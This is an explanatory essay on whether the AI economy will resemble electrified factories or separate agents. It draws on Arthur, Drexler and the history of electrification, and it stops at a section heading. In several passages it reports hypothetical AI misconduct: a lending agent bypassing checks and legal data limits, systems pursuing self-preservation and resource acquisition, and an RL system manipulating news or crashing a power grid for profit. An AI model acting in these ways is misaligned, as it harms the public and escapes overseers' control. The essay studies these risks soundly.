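# Will the AI economy resemble electrified factories and the Internet, or a set of separate agents?

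## What are the two pictures of an AI economy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of software techniques for doing work that used to need human judgement, such as reading a contract, recognising a face or writing a program. Firms in most industries now use some AI. Economists, computer scientists and people who study the risks of AI disagree about what kind of economy will result, and two pictures recur in their debate.

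In one picture, AI spreads the way electricity and the Internet did. Thousands of firms fit it into thousands of mostly routine processes, and any intelligence the economy gains lies in how these processes work together. No single system has a goal or a view of the whole. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2017), in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describe versions of this picture. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread gradually.

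In the other picture, firms build general agents, programs that take a broad instruction, make a plan and carry it out. Using AI is more like hiring a very capable manager than installing a motor. A few such agents, or the few companies that supply them, could end up running much of the economy.

### General-purpose technologies

The comparison with electricity rests on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which is one that most industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions where people use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in 1995. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), they presented such technologies as engines of growth whose impact depends on complementary innovation across sectors. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity,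 semiconductors and the Internet as historical examples. It also lists the factory system and chemical engineering, so a general-purpose technology need not be a machine.

Further invention by users is the criterion that best separates these technologies from merely popular products. Every industry buys house paint, and the paint gets better over the years, but few buyers invent anything because of it. By contrast, the power companies' customers included the makers of washing machines and electric furnaces, who invented products that the power companies had not. Such inventions raise demand for the underlying technology, which pays for improving it, and the improvements make more inventions worthwhile. Economists expect this loop to produce sustained growth.

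*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI meets all three criteria. AI has applications in nearly every sector; its capabilities improve with more computing power, better algorithms and more data; and it makes new inventions possible in medicine, finance, transport and research. On this account, the indirect effects may be substantially larger than the immediate productivity gains. The first two claims are easy to accept. The third is harder to check now, because the most important inventions may come years after the technology.

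Electricity has no goals, but the three criteria for a general-purpose technology do not exclude a technology that has them. *The Agentic Economy* treats AI as also able to take part in economic action by preparing, executing, monitoring and verifying it. AI could therefore meet all three criteria and still enter the economy as agents.

### Models, services, workflows and agents

Most of the systems in this debate start from a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many tasks. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how this works for language models. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a text, then fine-tune it, for example by training it to choose outputs that human evaluators would rate highly. Filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that the user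 generally does not see) can further change the output.

A model in this state still needs software around it before it can do much in a business. In *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the basic building block is a model with retrieval (the ability to look things up), tools and memory added. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) compares the model to a brain and the memory and tools to a body.

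ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how much the software around a model can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract turn-based games whose rules and aims the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, connected OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to the games through two different harnesses, the software that passes information between model and game. With a plain harness, in which the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, the best score was 62.7%. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, the best score was 99.9%. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that explains little of the gap. At the highest setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with reasoning effort set to "none" they were 35.2% and 96.7%.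 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in the higher numbers, but ARC Prize's own runs also showed a large gain. A claim about what a model can do is therefore a claim about that model inside some system, and firms can put the same model inside very different systems.

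An AI service is a system that does a bounded task on request, within a set scope and budget. Drexler says services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation, where the job ends once the service returns the translated text. The task is bounded, but the knowledge behind it need not be. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering and still only translate.

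A workflow is a process whose steps people fixed in advance, with AI carrying out some of them. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* represents it as a directed graph, a diagram whose points are stages and whose arrows show which stage depends on which. Even in an elaborate workflow, a programmer has set every route the work can take. For example, Anthropic describes some workflows that sort incoming questions and send the hard ones to a stronger model, and others that run the same check several times and count the votes.

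An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal someone gives it, and acts through tools. According to Anthropic, agents are typically just language models using tools in a loop. The model takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action, until it finishes or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Nobody can draw the graph of its steps beforehand, because they depend on what the agent finds along the way. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, notes that many authors use an older test from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. By that test, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own observations and learning.

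The line between workflows and agents is blurry. Anthropic calls it a workflow when a central model splits a job into subtasks that no one specified in advance and assigns them to other models. By the definitions above, such a system is already somewhat like an agent.

People can also easily mistake software that runs unattended for an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, the extent to which a system is designed to operate without user involvement, from agency, which has more to do with abilities such as changing its surroundings through tools. A program that runs calculations in the background all day, as plenty of old business software does, can have a great deal of autonomy but very little agency.

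In this debate, a system's "goal" is a target that its choices serve, so its steps change with circumstances while the target stays the same. The word doesn't imply consciousness or desire. An agent may pursue a different target from the one its firm set. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty of specifying an agent's goal to that of writing an employment contract, which can never cover every case, and conclude that nobody can be sure what today's agents are optimising.

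### A loan in a shop

An example from Arthur illustrates these definitions. At a financial technology company in China, he saw a phone app for borrowing money while shopping. The app sent the customer's voice to online algorithms that checked identity. Other algorithms queried the customer's bank accounts, credit history and social-media profile, and still others evaluated the results. Within seconds, a credit offer appeared on the phone.

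Suppose a lender builds a simplified version of this app out of separate AI services that run in a fixed order. A shopper wants to borrow $400 for a washing machine. One service matches her voice to a stored sample. Another finds her income and regular spending in her bank records. A third fetches her credit history, and a last step looks up the interest rate in the lender's table and displays the offer. If the credit bureau does not answer, the code specifies whether to refuse the request or pass it to a clerk. None of the services can make a loan on its own, and no part of the software has the goal of lending more. That goal belongs to the lender's managers, who designed the sequence and can change it.

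Now suppose that the lender gives one agent access to the same services, a budget, and an instruction to profitably increase the total amount the lender has out on loan. The agent decides how to do this. It might leave the checks as they were, or it might drop a check that costs more than it saves, try higher rates on Saturdays, buy advertising, or offer shops a commission. This example is invented and goes beyond what Arthur saw, but people in the industry already discuss instructions like this. Hadfield and Koh quote one from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent gets $100,000 and must make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

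The shopper with the washing machine may see the same offer in both cases, but the two systems respond differently to a change, such as a law that bans the use of certain data. With fixed services, a person has to notice the problem and rewrite the sequence. An agent may find a way around the missing data by itself, which the lender may or may not approve of.

### Four questions in one dispute

People who argue about the two pictures often treat four separate questions as one: how fast AI spreads, whether the systems pursue goals, where the intelligence is located, and who controls it.

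Speed here means how fast a technology spreads through firms and households after its invention, a process called diffusion. For the loan app, it is the time from the first working version until most lenders use something like it. That time depends only partly on the quality of the software, because lenders also have to retrain staff, connect old databases and satisfy regulators. They would have to do this whether they installed fixed services or an agent.

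The question about goals is whether any program is given the goal of profit and works out the steps itself, as the agent with the loan book does, or whether people have already turned that goal into steps. The question concerns only the software, because every lender wants profit and so every lending system serves a goal in some sense.

Location is the least familiar of the four. Arthur defines intelligence as the ability to sense a situation and act appropriately. By that definition, intelligence can be a network property, which a set of interacting parts has as a whole but no single part has. The chain of loan services can sense a customer and respond appropriately, though no single service in it could. Even when an agent is in charge, much of the ability to lend well lies outside it if it buys in its identity checks, credit scores and forecasts.

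Whoever can change an AI system's terms, raise its price or switch it off controls it. Five loan services may belong to five companies or to one, or five companies may run them on the same foundation model, rented from a sixth. Arthur expected the components of this kind of intelligence to pass gradually into the public domain, which would limit the advantage of large or early firms. Drexler argues in his report that automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. Wide use does not guarantee many suppliers, since whole cities have bought their electricity from one company.

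The five invented cases below show how freely the answers can combine.

| Lending in practice | Spread | Goals in the software | Where the intelligence sits | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lenders assemble checks from many vendors over twenty years | Slow | No | Across the services | Many firms |
| Each bank builds a lending agent, and regulators approve them one at a time | Slow | Yes | In each agent | Many firms |
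| Every lender adopts the app within two years, all on one company's model | Fast | No | Across the services | One supplier |
| Thousands of lending agents compete and sell loans to one another | Fast | Yes | Partly in the market between them | Many firms |
| One firm's agent takes over most consumer lending | Fast | Yes | In one system | One firm |

The small lenders with their many vendors fit the electricity picture, and the single firm's agent fits the most extreme form of the rival picture. The remaining cases fit neither, and proving that AI spreads slowly, or that businesses prefer agents, would not rule most of them out. Some answers may still make others more likely. For instance, if agents work far better with the best available model, their success could also concentrate control.

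For growth, what matters most is speed, along with the inventions of AI's users, which *AI and the Economy* predicts will outweigh AI's direct gains. For competition, control matters most, and Hadfield and Koh see open questions about how agents will change market power and the size of firms. Safety depends on all four, since *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment as routes to catastrophe alongside a misaligned autonomous system. It adds that failures could become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, which could happen as easily in an economy of loan services as in an economy of agents.

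## How could intelligence belong to a network rather than to one agent?

Arthur and Drexler both think that intelligence could belong to networks far larger than the chain of loan services. Arthur came to the idea from what computers were already doing in airports and harbours, and Drexler from a dispute about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at intellectual work.

### The second economy

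*The second economy* (Arthur, 2011) begins with an airline passenger checking in. Twenty years earlier, she would have handed a paper ticket to a clerk, who registered her and checked in her luggage. By 2011, she could put a card into a machine and get a boarding pass in three or four seconds. In that time, computers looked up her flight, travel history and seat, and checked her name against security records. Others contacted passport control and connecting flights, and began adjusting the seating to balance the aircraft's weight.

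Freight handling in Rotterdam changed in a similar way. People with clipboards used to register each shipment, check the paperwork and call ahead. Now a gate reads a radio tag on the shipment, and computers at the shipper, the depots and the destinations exchange messages and reroute it if necessary.

Arthur called all these exchanges the second economy. People design it but don't directly run it. It makes nothing tangible, but it sends bills, tracks stock, executes trades and helps to navigate aircraft. He roughly estimated its size by assuming that digitisation adds 2.4 percent a year to output. At that rate, output doubles in about 30 years, so by 2025 the extra output would equal the whole American economy of 1995. Arthur admitted that the figures were open to dispute. The method also attributes to computers the output of all the lorries and workers they help, so it is a better guide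 to the importance of digitisation than to the size of a separate economy of machines.

Arthur based his claim about intelligence on biology. An *E. coli* bacterium in an uneven glucose solution swims towards the higher concentration, and biologists call this intelligent because the bacterium senses something, changes its internal state and reacts appropriately. A primitive jellyfish does the same with a net of nerves and no brain. Arthur thought the digital network was becoming a nerve net for the physical economy, much as the Industrial Revolution had given it muscles. He wrote that "collective automation" had arrived, rather than the factories full of individual robots that people in 1930 might have pictured.

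By 2017 Arthur was focusing more on where intelligence was located. Cheap sensors had produced enormous amounts of data, and statistical methods could turn the data into associations, such as linking a pattern of pixels to a face or a customer profile to the decision "issue a $1.2 million mortgage". Firms could draw on these functions as if from a library. He compared the change to printing, which took information out of manuscripts in monasteries and made it public. Judgement was likewise moving from employees' heads into algorithms that many firms could use.

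### Traffic with no one in charge

Arthur's clearest example of intelligence without a controller is road traffic. He imagines driverless cars in special lanes, exchanging messages with each other, with markers in the road and with traffic lights. The lights and markers also exchange messages with other parts of the road system.

To extend his example, suppose a lorry breaks down in one lane. The car behind it detects the obstacle, brakes, and broadcasts its position and speed. Cars further back slow down before the lorry is in view. Cars in the next lane receive the same messages and leave gaps for the blocked cars to move into. The road markers register the slower traffic and signal the lights at the previous junction, which let fewer vehicles onto the road. A mile away, cars heading for the junction recalculate their routes and turn off early. After a few minutes, traffic is flowing around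 the lorry.

No person or program planned this. Each car used only its own destination and the messages it received, and each set of lights used local counts. Yet the traffic as a whole did roughly what a good police officer with a complete map would have ordered. It sensed a situation and acted appropriately, which meets Arthur's definition of intelligence. That ability belongs to the whole system because no single car could have rerouted the others.

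The traffic example depends on good rules. If every car picks the same residential street as its detour, the result is a second traffic jam, even though the messages still flow and each car follows its program. Engineers have to anticipate this and write rules that spread the cars out, and someone has to decide how much traffic the residents should put up with. So the system can run without a controller, but people have already decided much of what counts as appropriate. The example is also a forecast, unlike the airport and the harbour. In 2011 Arthur expected such traffic in Los Angeles in about fifteen years.

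### Prices and language models

Markets are an older example of coordination without a controller. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that market prices summarise economic relations too complex for anyone to grasp. When the price of coffee beans goes up, a café owner buys less or charges more, and a grower on another continent plants more. Neither needs to know whether the cause was a frost in Brazil or a strike at a port to respond appropriately.

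A price works as a signal because it leaves out nearly everything, but a network that relies on such signals can't respond to what they omit, which is sometimes important. Farrell and colleagues point out that market prices may not include the harm from carbon emissions. They also describe how central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability built up before the 2008 crisis.

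Hayek's market also differs from Arthur's traffic because it is made up of agents, buyers and sellers who have goals, make plans and invent things. Farrell and colleagues say that markets and similar institutions work only because people can perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals. Hayek therefore supports the half of the network thesis that says coordination does not need a central mind, but he gives no reason to think that it can do without minds altogether.

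Farrell and colleagues also argue that large AI models are themselves a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies. On their account, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's outputs during training. The model summarises and rearranges what these people wrote. This network differs from Arthur's because its members are people who mostly did their part before the conversation began. Farrell and colleagues expect the effects of large models to differ markedly from those of steam or electric power.

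They also claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that more data and computing power won't change this. They allowed that some future artificial system might perceive, learn and act as people do, but in March 2025 they considered all such systems very far from human abilities. That judgement has held up poorly, since by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was scoring highly on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. They are right that the models learned from the writing of millions of people, but a model with that origin can still work as an agent.

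### General intelligence as a set of services

Arthur wanted to explain automatic check-in and instant credit. Drexler took on the harder task of showing that even superintelligence could take the form of many separate services. Much of the earlier work on the subject, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), studied a single machine that improves itself and then acts on the world to achieve its goals. Drexler called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services.

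Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A program can write another program without changing itself, so software can develop new capabilities without one system containing them all. General intelligence could therefore be one service among many, used to develop new services. It seems natural that a general AI would have to contain everything it can do because people develop their capabilities by learning, which happens within one brain.

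For example, suppose a port wants to predict which containers will arrive damaged, and no existing service does this. Following Drexler's list of development tasks, one service interprets the request and asks the port what counts as damage. Other services propose designs, and others build and test the most promising ones. Once the predictor is in use, more services monitor it, collect complaints and produce upgrades. The predictor only predicts damage, and the services that built it move on to the next client. Together, the services can now do something they could not do before, although none of them modified itself.

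Drexler argues that nothing limits this process to simple requests. If advances in AI let people automate any human task step by step, people can also automate the human tasks that make up AI research. Better AI would then speed up the development of better AI without any single system rewriting itself. The conclusion follows, but it rests on a big assumption, which Drexler presents as a hypothesis.

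Drexler also separates learning from doing. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he performs well. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. In people the two abilities nearly always go together, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a model and then releasing a fixed version. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, pools the records of a whole fleet, trains and tests an improved driving system, and sends it to every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and no car has to learn anything itself. In Drexler's scheme, no component needs to combine experience, skill, goals and the power to change itself, as the single machine in the older picture did.

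Agents are one kind of product among many in this scheme. Drexler meant "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". A complete set of services would include one that coordinates the others behind a single interface. This service would differ from a general agent in its internal organisation, so a client might be unable to tell them apart.

Drexler argues that a group of very capable services need not amount to a single agent, because a system made of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and so ranks all outcomes consistently. In a standard example from voting theory, three services rank three plans. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each ranking is consistent, but if the services vote on the plans in pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and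 C beats A, each by two votes to one. A utility function for the group would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

So a group of rational agents can fail to be a rational agent itself, though the example does not show that it always will. If the three services had the same ranking, or if one of them decided which votes to hold, the group could behave very much like a single agent. Whether AI components would collude in practice is a separate question.

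### A resource without drives

Drexler restated his position in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the start of 2026 that drew together twenty-seven earlier articles. Its central claim is that intelligence is a resource, not an entity. Many copies of the same model can run at once, each with different instructions and most of them briefly, so it makes little sense to ask what "the AI" wants. A better question is what people should do with the capacity they have, as with electric power.

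Clark (2026) described this in *Import AI 441* as a move from singular systems to an ecology. He also predicted that the Internet would become a predator-prey ecology of scrapers, humans and AI agents. The word "ecology" fits Clark's Internet better than Drexler's theory, because animals in an ecology look after themselves, and Drexler argues that AI systems need not do so.

Employers treat labour as a resource, but workers have their own aims, so calling AI a resource does not settle whether it has aims. Drexler therefore needs another reason to think that AI comes without drives of its own, and *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) offers one based on selection.

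Evolution selects whole organisms. Every ancestor of every living thing survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation came before every other ability. AI developers instead select parameter values that reduce errors on training tasks, model designs that learn efficiently, and data that leads to the behaviour they want. None of this rewards a model for its own survival. Drexler concludes that AI systems will by default apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, and will have no underlying drive to keep themselves going. He compares the process to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which people selected for usefulness, leaving them somewhat less fit for life in the wild.

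This is a good argument against assuming that any sufficiently intelligent system must want to survive. It is weaker as a forecast, as the comparison with animals shows. A sheepdog is useful to the farmer but still wants food, because breeders started with animals that already had drives. Language models start from the writing of people who have drives, and Drexler acknowledges that they learn patterns of human goal-seeking from it and can act on them when the context brings them out. He expects these patterns to be easier to change than a foundational drive. That may be right, but only experiments with real models can settle it.

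In a note, he lists other ways goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour could arise. They include reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) in interactive environments, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure on AI and corporate entities. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers and governments can change.

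Economic pressure continues to select AI systems after training, because firms keep and copy the ones that make money and drop the rest. In 2019 Drexler observed that software avoids being discarded by being useful. He compared the effect to a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light, and pointed out that the global economy moves towards more resources and better technology in this way without having a will. But if customers came to prefer systems that stick with a goal for months and work around obstacles, the market would select for persistence, even if no developer set out to produce it.

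### Plans that people choose

In later essays, Drexler also proposes organising powerful AI in what he calls a Structured Agency Architecture. Several models propose competing plans, and others look for flaws in them. People choose a plan with advice from AI. Specialised systems then carry out the parts, each with a limited task, budget and authority, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. He took the pattern from large human projects such as Moon missions, which can succeed even though no single person understands everything about them and no unified agent controls them.

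A lender could use this design instead of the agent told to increase its lending. One model suggests lower rates for repeat customers, and another suggests paying shops a commission. A third predicts that the commission would attract people already in debt. The manager chooses the lower rates, for two months and up to $2 million of new loans. One service applies the rates, and another reports missed payments every week. The manager has the goal of growth, and the plan states it, but no program is still working toward it after the two months end.

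Drexler says he produced *Framework for a Hypercapable World* in a similar way. Claude identified and summarised the core ideas of the earlier articles, and he steered the revisions and edited the result.

The design is only as good as the human choices in it. A manager can think about three proposals a month, but with forty a day will probably accept whichever one the software ranks first, so the ranking effectively determines the decision. Drexler would presumably reply that AI advisers can make the choices easier to understand. However, using them makes the manager more dependent on them.

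A comment in *the open agency model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. A system can also drift in a bad direction even when every component behaves well. The comment concludes that one has to examine particular designs in detail, which seems right. Drexler's plans include procedures for revising the plans, which help if someone has both the authority and the motive to use them.

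### Is this general intelligence?

A bacterium meets Arthur's definition of intelligence, and a thermostat arguably does too. This low bar was enough for his purpose, since a check-in machine can replace a clerk without being intelligent in any richer sense. But a network that could rival a general agent would also have to handle problems nobody had prepared for.

Suppose volcanic ash closes the airspace over Europe for a week. Arthur's network of airline computers can cancel flights and rebook passengers according to its rules, but people have to think of hiring coaches or asking regulators whether the airline's aircraft can safely fly through thin ash. The network responds appropriately to the range of situations its designers foresaw, and they extend that range when it proves too narrow.

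Drexler's network could expand what it can do by developing new services, so his version has a much better claim to general intelligence. But that claim depends on how well the development services work, and connecting more programs does not create them. In 2019 Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. The best existing examples of generally intelligent networks are economies and research communities, and these contain millions of people, who are general agents. Nobody has yet shown that a network made only of narrow parts can be generally intelligent.

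Foundation models have made the components of AI systems less narrow. When Arthur wrote in 2017, an algorithm that could read lips could not recognise faces, and firms had to combine many such algorithms. A single model can now translate, write programs and draw up plans, so some of the combining he described happens inside one model. The subtitle of a June 2025 essay listed by Drexler in *AI Prospects* suggests his answer: "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A system can use a generalist as one component among others, but if the same model proposes the plans, criticises them and monitors the results, most of the system's intelligence comes from that model, and a diagram that shows these roles as separate boxes overstates the system's variety.

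The coordinating service is another difficulty, because a program that accepts any request, divides it into tasks, calls on other services and checks their work is itself an agent. Drexler can accept this, since he objects to agents with open-ended goals but not to agents that do a limited job. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, however, have doubted that limited jobs are enough for what people will want from AI.

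### Unnecessary things that people build anyway

Arthur wrote that there "doesn't need to be" a controller at the centre of an intelligent system. This is a claim about what is possible, and people may still choose to build a central controller. A city might buy a central traffic system to get ambulances through faster, or because it prefers to deal with one supplier. Arthur mentions autonomous air-traffic control as something that large technology companies could create directly. Even in Hayek's market, many of the buyers and sellers are firms with a chief executive.

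Drexler makes a stronger claim, that self-improving general agents would offer "no compelling value". If services can provide the designs, proofs and medical care that clients want, a client gains little by ordering a riskier machine that is harder to build. Yet he also wrote that such agents would probably appear "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to create them, and that advanced services would make them easier to build. These claims are compatible, since a few ambitious researchers would be enough to produce a general agent even if most customers had no use for one. Drexler hoped that this would happen only after the world had superintelligent services to defend itself.

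Drexler's report gives reasons why powerful agents might come later and matter less than people expect. Citing him for the view that the AI economy will contain no such agents is a misreading.

### Prediction or advice?

In the 2019 report, Drexler said his model both describes how AI develops and recommends a way to develop it. The two claims are easy to confuse, but different evidence bears on each.

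| Drexler's claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research becomes automated task by task, with no need for a self-modifying agent | Prediction | A self-modifying agent overtakes the ordinary research process |
| High-level services arrive before comparable general agents | Prediction | General agents reach the same abilities first |
| Self-improving general agents add little value for clients | Economic judgement | Clients pay more for them and get better results |
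| High capability does not require lasting goals of a system's own | Claim about what is possible | Capable systems acquire such goals whatever their design |
| Developers should keep tasks bounded and leave large choices to people | Advice | Bounded designs turn out less safe, or too slow for anyone to use |

Drexler's later essays lean towards the last two rows. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* disclaims prediction and discusses what people could do if the technology succeeds. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a reader who has followed him for more than a decade, says he is trying to make readers aware of what people could build, which is not quite predicting or prescribing. The guide adds that he says little about when people would want agents or how far economic power will concentrate. Both are among the main things a forecaster of the AI economy would need to know.

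The 2026 essay claims some credit for foresight, saying that systems with many components have become dominant, orchestration has become central, and "agentic" workflows organize task-focused behaviour. The first two trends are weak evidence for either a network or separate agents, because a single agent with a search engine, a memory and a tool for running code also has many components. The third would be better evidence for a network, but only if people, rather than the software, still decide the steps.

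Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Drexler agrees that this is often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, and that such systems might get around the constraints people put on them. But he denies that high capability requires such systems.

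In an example from his 2019 report, someone gives a reinforcement-learning system full access to the Internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make it fall. Building it would require only a careless objective and enough access, not a new theory of mind. The instruction to the lender's agent to keep profitably increasing the amount on loan is careless in the same way, because it sets no upper limit or end date.

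## What did the automation of factories and telephone exchanges show?

Drexler compares AI with electric power, which factories in the United States took about forty years to adopt in place of steam. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed that change largely from engineering journals of the time. The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used electrification to explain why a later wave of electronics had done so little for measured productivity.

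### From one engine to many motors

In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

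Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. In 1895 a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The mill now got cheap, convenient power by wire from a dam upriver, but almost nothing had changed on the factory floor.

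During the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had its own motor and a short shaft. When a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for proposals in 1893, two manufacturers offered large motors to turn the usual long shafts. General Electric offered seventeen smaller ones, mounted on the ceiling, for groups of machines. The mill accepted General Electric's bid, although it was the most expensive. Group drive let a firm stop one group while the others ran, and put related machines together in one workshop.

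The last step, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether. The US Government Printing Office was running presses this way by 1899, but unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War. Some plants never switched to it, and one shoe factory in Maine was still turning its long shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

### Twenty machines, five in use

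Suppose a workshop has twenty machines, each of which needs 1 horsepower (hp) when it is working. One large motor turns a common shaft, and the shaft and belts take 10 hp to keep moving. Friction varies little with the number of machines in use, so with *n* machines working the shop draws 10 + *n* hp. With a separate motor on each machine, it draws only *n*. (Both sums ignore losses inside the motors.)

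| Machines in use | Common shaft | Separate motors | Power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 hp | 20 hp | One third |
| 5 | 15 hp | 5 hp | Two thirds |

The figures are invented but realistic, since engineers of the period estimated that shafting used between a third and three-quarters of a steam engine's power. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer version of Devine's study, reports a real test at the Government Printing Office. Separate motors used 12 percent less energy per printed impression than group drive when all 13 presses were running, and about 42 percent less when only five were.

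These savings alone would not have justified rebuilding a factory, because energy was usually only half a percent to 3 percent of the cost of making something. If the workshop spends $100,000 a year, $2,000 of it on power, then cutting its power use by two-thirds saves about $1,300. It must also buy much more motor capacity to give each machine its own motor. A shared motor can be sized for the average load, because the machines rarely all work hard at once, but a machine's own motor has to handle that machine's peak. Separate motors often had five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one.

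### What changed once the shafts were gone

Without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Removing the overhead belts made room for cranes, lamps and skylights, and grease no longer dripped and blew around the room. A motor on each machine also kept a steadier speed than a belt, which slipped under load. A growing firm could add a department without having to rehang shafts and belts.

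Drawing on manufacturers' reports, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, wrote in 1901 that output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. If the invented workshop produces 25 percent more for the same $100,000, then, leaving aside the extra materials, its cost per unit falls by a fifth, about fifteen times the saving on power.

The reports deserve some caution, because many came from electrical engineers and equipment makers who wanted more motors in use, and few involved a careful comparison. Some of the gain also came before unit drive, as firms with group drive had already built specialised workshops and found that work moved through them faster. At both steps owners gained by reorganising the work, and unit drive let them reorganise far more of it.

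### A slow change and a sudden surge

The national figures show the delay. The shares in this table are calculated from the horsepower figures in Devine's longer study, and the two productivity columns are indexes with 1879 set to 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
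| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the power in American factories, but output per hour had been growing at the same modest pace for decades, and output per unit of capital had been falling. Both rose sharply in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measure the change using total factor productivity, which compares output with the combined input of capital and labour. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 percent a year for some thirty years, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Economists have since described a similar delay with computers, which they call the productivity J-curve.

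Much of the delay was rational, because an old factory with shafts still worked and its owner would have lost money by scrapping it early. Unit drive therefore went mainly into new buildings. The machines also had to change. Lathes came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range to individual motors. Cheap power from central stations arrived only in the 1910s. Even a firm with cheap power and the right machines could arrange the machines badly. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge, because a motor alone did not raise output.

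All of this is complementary investment, and the users pay most of its cost. A better motor in 1900 would have done little to make a mill owner electrify sooner if his building was usable for another twenty years.

### How much of the 1920s was due to electricity?

David and Wright, who make the case for electricity, think technology alone doesn't explain the surge. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted it, and laws passed in the early 1920s closed it off. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher relative to general prices than it had been ten years earlier. Employers paying these wages hired more selectively and tried to keep their workers. In the same decade, other manufacturers copied Henry Ford's assembly line, which suited electric power but was a separate invention.

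Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause rather than isolated inventions. This is only weak evidence that electricity drove the surge, because expensive labour was a common cause too. Better evidence is that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries where electrification had gone further, although well-managed industries may have both electrified sooner and used their capital better.

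Britain's experience makes it hard to credit electric motors with the whole American surge in productivity. By the late 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, and they had got there quickly, with much of the technology already worked out abroad. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing also rose, from 0.6 percent a year before the war to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. But the acceleration was far smaller than in America. David and Wright suggest that American firms benefited from long experience of high wages and a growing supply of high-school graduates, who learned new routines easily. The comparison is rough and cannot isolate the effect of schooling or management, because Britain also lost export markets in the 1920s and had an overvalued currency.

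### Ninety years to replace an operator

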